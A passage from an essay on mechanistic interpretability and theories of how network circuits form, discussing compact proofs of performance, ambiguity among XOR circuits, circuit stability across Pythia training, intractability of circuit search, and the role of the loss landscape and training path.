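So far, researchers have usually observed a component before explaining how it forms. This is a sensible way to choose problems, but it means theorists often know the answer before they start. The most convincing derivations therefore also predict something nobody had looked for, such as what happens when the data changes.

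### Proving what a finished network does

A proof about a finished network can meet the fifth requirement without explaining anything about formation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks had one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

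The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. Researchers could check the accuracy without knowing any of this by running a network on all $64^4$ inputs (about 17 million sequences). That gives a perfect bound, but the number of sequences grows too quickly for this method to be practical on larger problems.

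Gross and colleagues used their understanding of the head to check fewer cases. For example, to prove that the network is right on the sequence 5, 12, 40, 9, they can check simpler sequences such as 5, 5, 40, 9 and 12, 12, 40, 9. Each keeps the same largest number and the same last number and has at most three different numbers. If the network is right on all the simpler sequences of this kind, it must also be right on the original.

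| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check the simpler sequences | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also use a simplified account of the attention and copying | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The bounds get weaker because a proof has to cover the worst case for anything it leaves out. Suppose a simplified account leaves out 10,000 small errors of size 0.001. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.1. Without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for a total of 10. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the weight matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed essentially nothing. They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

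Gross and colleagues point out that their results concern fixed weights, while Nichani and colleagues prove that gradient descent creates the mechanism. Writing $\theta$ for the finished weights, $\theta_0$ for the random starting weights, $\theta_T$ for the weights after training, and $G$ for the set of weights that implement the mechanism, the two kinds of claim are

$$\Pr_x\left[\text{correct answer on } x \text{ with weights } \theta\right] \ge b, \qquad \Pr_{\theta_0}\left[\theta_T \in G\right] \ge 1-\delta.$$

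The claim on the left concerns one set of weights and averages over inputs $x$, so it would be just as true if someone had typed the weights in by hand. The claim on the right averages over starting weights and would cover every seed at once, whereas Gross and colleagues had to repeat their calculation for each of the 151 networks. A complete explanation needs the claim on the right and a proof that every set of weights in $G$ is accurate. That proof will probably run into the same difficulty with small errors, because real training leaves many small weights that no simple description of the mechanism includes.

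### If several explanations fit one network

All of this assumes that researchers can identify which mechanism formed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) show how difficult that can be even in a very small network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A".

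Researchers ran every possible part of a network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. When they tried to describe each neuron as a logic gate, they found an average of 536 consistent descriptions per circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to locate them in the network, with perfect scores for both algorithms. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000.

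Some of this ambiguity comes from giving simple names to continuous values. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 0.3 when only B is true, 0.9 when only A is true and 1 when both are. If we count anything above 0.1 as "on", the neuron computes "A or B". With a threshold of 0.6, it is on exactly when A is true. A derivation of the updates would predict the four activations themselves, so we would not have to choose between these names.

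The number of circuits is a more serious problem. Running a circuit alone shows that it could compute XOR, but not that the full network uses it, since there all the parts run together. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that also account for the parts a circuit leaves out. Training history might also help, because two circuits that work equally well at the end may have formed at different times or may respond differently to a change in the data. Nobody seems to have tried this on the XOR networks. Some of them may really contain several working XOR circuits, as Singh and colleagues' transformer contained several induction heads.

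Méloux and colleagues also consider whether a unique explanation is necessary. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions. If two accounts of formation made the same predictions for every change to the data, the starting weights and the optimizer, choosing between them would matter little in practice, though matching predictions about only the finished network would be a much weaker test.

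### If the components keep changing

Another objection is that there may be no stable component to explain. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

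In the 160-million-parameter model, a head in layer 4 began copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens. The head abruptly stopped doing this at about 30 billion, but the model could still do the task, and the overall algorithm seemed to stay the same. In that algorithm, some heads detect the repeated name, others use this to direct attention away from it, and a final group copies the remaining name or lowers the score of the repeated one. Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step depended on the expected heads, and the scores stayed fairly stable, generally above 50%. The larger models used a similar algorithm, with small differences in the types of head involved.

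This suggests that we should explain why training produces heads that copy names, rather than why a particular head in layer 4 does it. But the evidence covers only one task in detail and one family of models, and a score just above 50% leaves room for other mechanisms. The study compares checkpoints and model sizes, but not random seeds.

Evidence about seeds is mixed. Biderman and colleagues cite a study in which the heads most responsible for distinguishing word senses were in different layers depending on the seed. They also cite cases where the higher-level mechanism varied, so models handled unusual inputs differently. In those cases, looking at a higher level would hide the variation without explaining it.

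A theory of formation can sometimes explain why training produces different neurons from different seeds. He et al. do this for modular addition when all frequencies start at the same size. The starting phases then determine which frequency a neuron keeps, by a rule that is the same for every seed. For larger models, a realistic aim might be to predict how likely each mechanism is to form.

### If reverse engineering is intractable

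Even if a network has a definite mechanism, finding it may take too long. The XOR network has only 18 connections, but there are $2^{18}$, or about 262,000, ways to choose which to keep. With 100 connections there would be about $10^{30}$. Méloux and colleagues cite work by Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham that found searching every circuit in a complex model to be intractable. They suggest that interpretability may therefore have fundamental limits.

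Hardness results like these usually rule out a fast method that works on every possible network. Networks produced by gradient descent are a special group, and knowing how they formed can make the search for their mechanisms much smaller. For example, the symmetry that Muşat and colleagues used confines a simplified transformer's weights to 19 dimensions, so the search can ignore the rest.

The strength of this reply depends on the theory behind it. Ordinary text has no such exact symmetry, and predicting what gradient descent will do could be intractable for some networks. Biderman and colleagues answer more modestly that a useful theory can be approximate and limited to certain settings. They point to genetics and thermodynamics, which make good predictions about processes that involve a lot of chance.

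### If the loss landscape is enough

One might also object to the third requirement, because the shape of the loss might explain the outcome of a training run without reference to its thousands of updates. Developmental interpretability, which uses the local learning coefficient, takes a similar approach. Simon and colleagues say it treats training as a series of transitions governed by the geometry of the loss, and they consider its goal the same as their own.

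They also report a 2025 result by Jeremy Cohen, one of the 14 authors, and others. When every update uses the full dataset, several common optimizers behave much like gradient flow with an added penalty on the curvature of the loss. The penalty depends on settings such as the step size. Researchers can then study a smooth path and ignore the small oscillations around it.

The third requirement allows this, since it does not ask anyone to follow every step. But the path still matters. Take a network with two weights and the loss $L = \tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. Every point where $ab=1$ is a perfect solution, so the landscape contains a whole curve of them. Gradient flow gives

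$$\dot a = (1-ab)\,b, \qquad \dot b = (1-ab)\,a,$$

which keeps $a^2-b^2$ constant. Starting from $(2, 0)$, training ends near $(2.06, 0.49)$, but starting from $(1, 0)$ it ends near $(1.27, 0.79)$. At a solution, the curvature is $a^2+b^2$, so a curvature penalty would pull the weights along the curve towards $(1, 1)$. The loss alone therefore does not determine the final weights. They also depend on the starting point and the optimizer.

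Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that the path training takes can determine whether a transformer trains successfully. They changed the order in which the attention and output weights train, while keeping the loss function the same. An explanation based on the loss landscape could meet the third requirement if it also explained which path training takes and which relation in the data shaped the landscape.

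### If engineering succeeds without theory

AI companies have built very capable models through experiment, benchmarks and corrections after training. Biderman and colleagues accept that this approach works but object that it gives little warning of failures and that what works at one scale may not work at the next. They also think it encourages superficial repairs. When the image generator DALL-E 2 mostly drew white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI left the model unchanged and made the pictures more varied by adding words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them.

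Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, for example in choosing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The best rate normally changes as a network gets wider, so engineers would have to search for it again in an expensive model. Theorists worked out how to scale the network's settings so that the best rate stays nearly constant. Engineers can then find it on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

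This is a success, but it does not show which mechanisms the network learns. The seven cases have produced few practical benefits so far. Ordering early training text by signals of circuit formation helped one model, but that did not require deriving any circuit. If the only goal is a higher benchmark score, trial and error may well still require fewer resources.

The practical case is stronger when the tests are inadequate. The test set did not reveal the line-1 shortcut in Wu and colleagues' transformer, and more tests of the same kind would not have either. The shortcut came from how the researchers generated the training programs, and with an account of formation they could have identified it before training the network.
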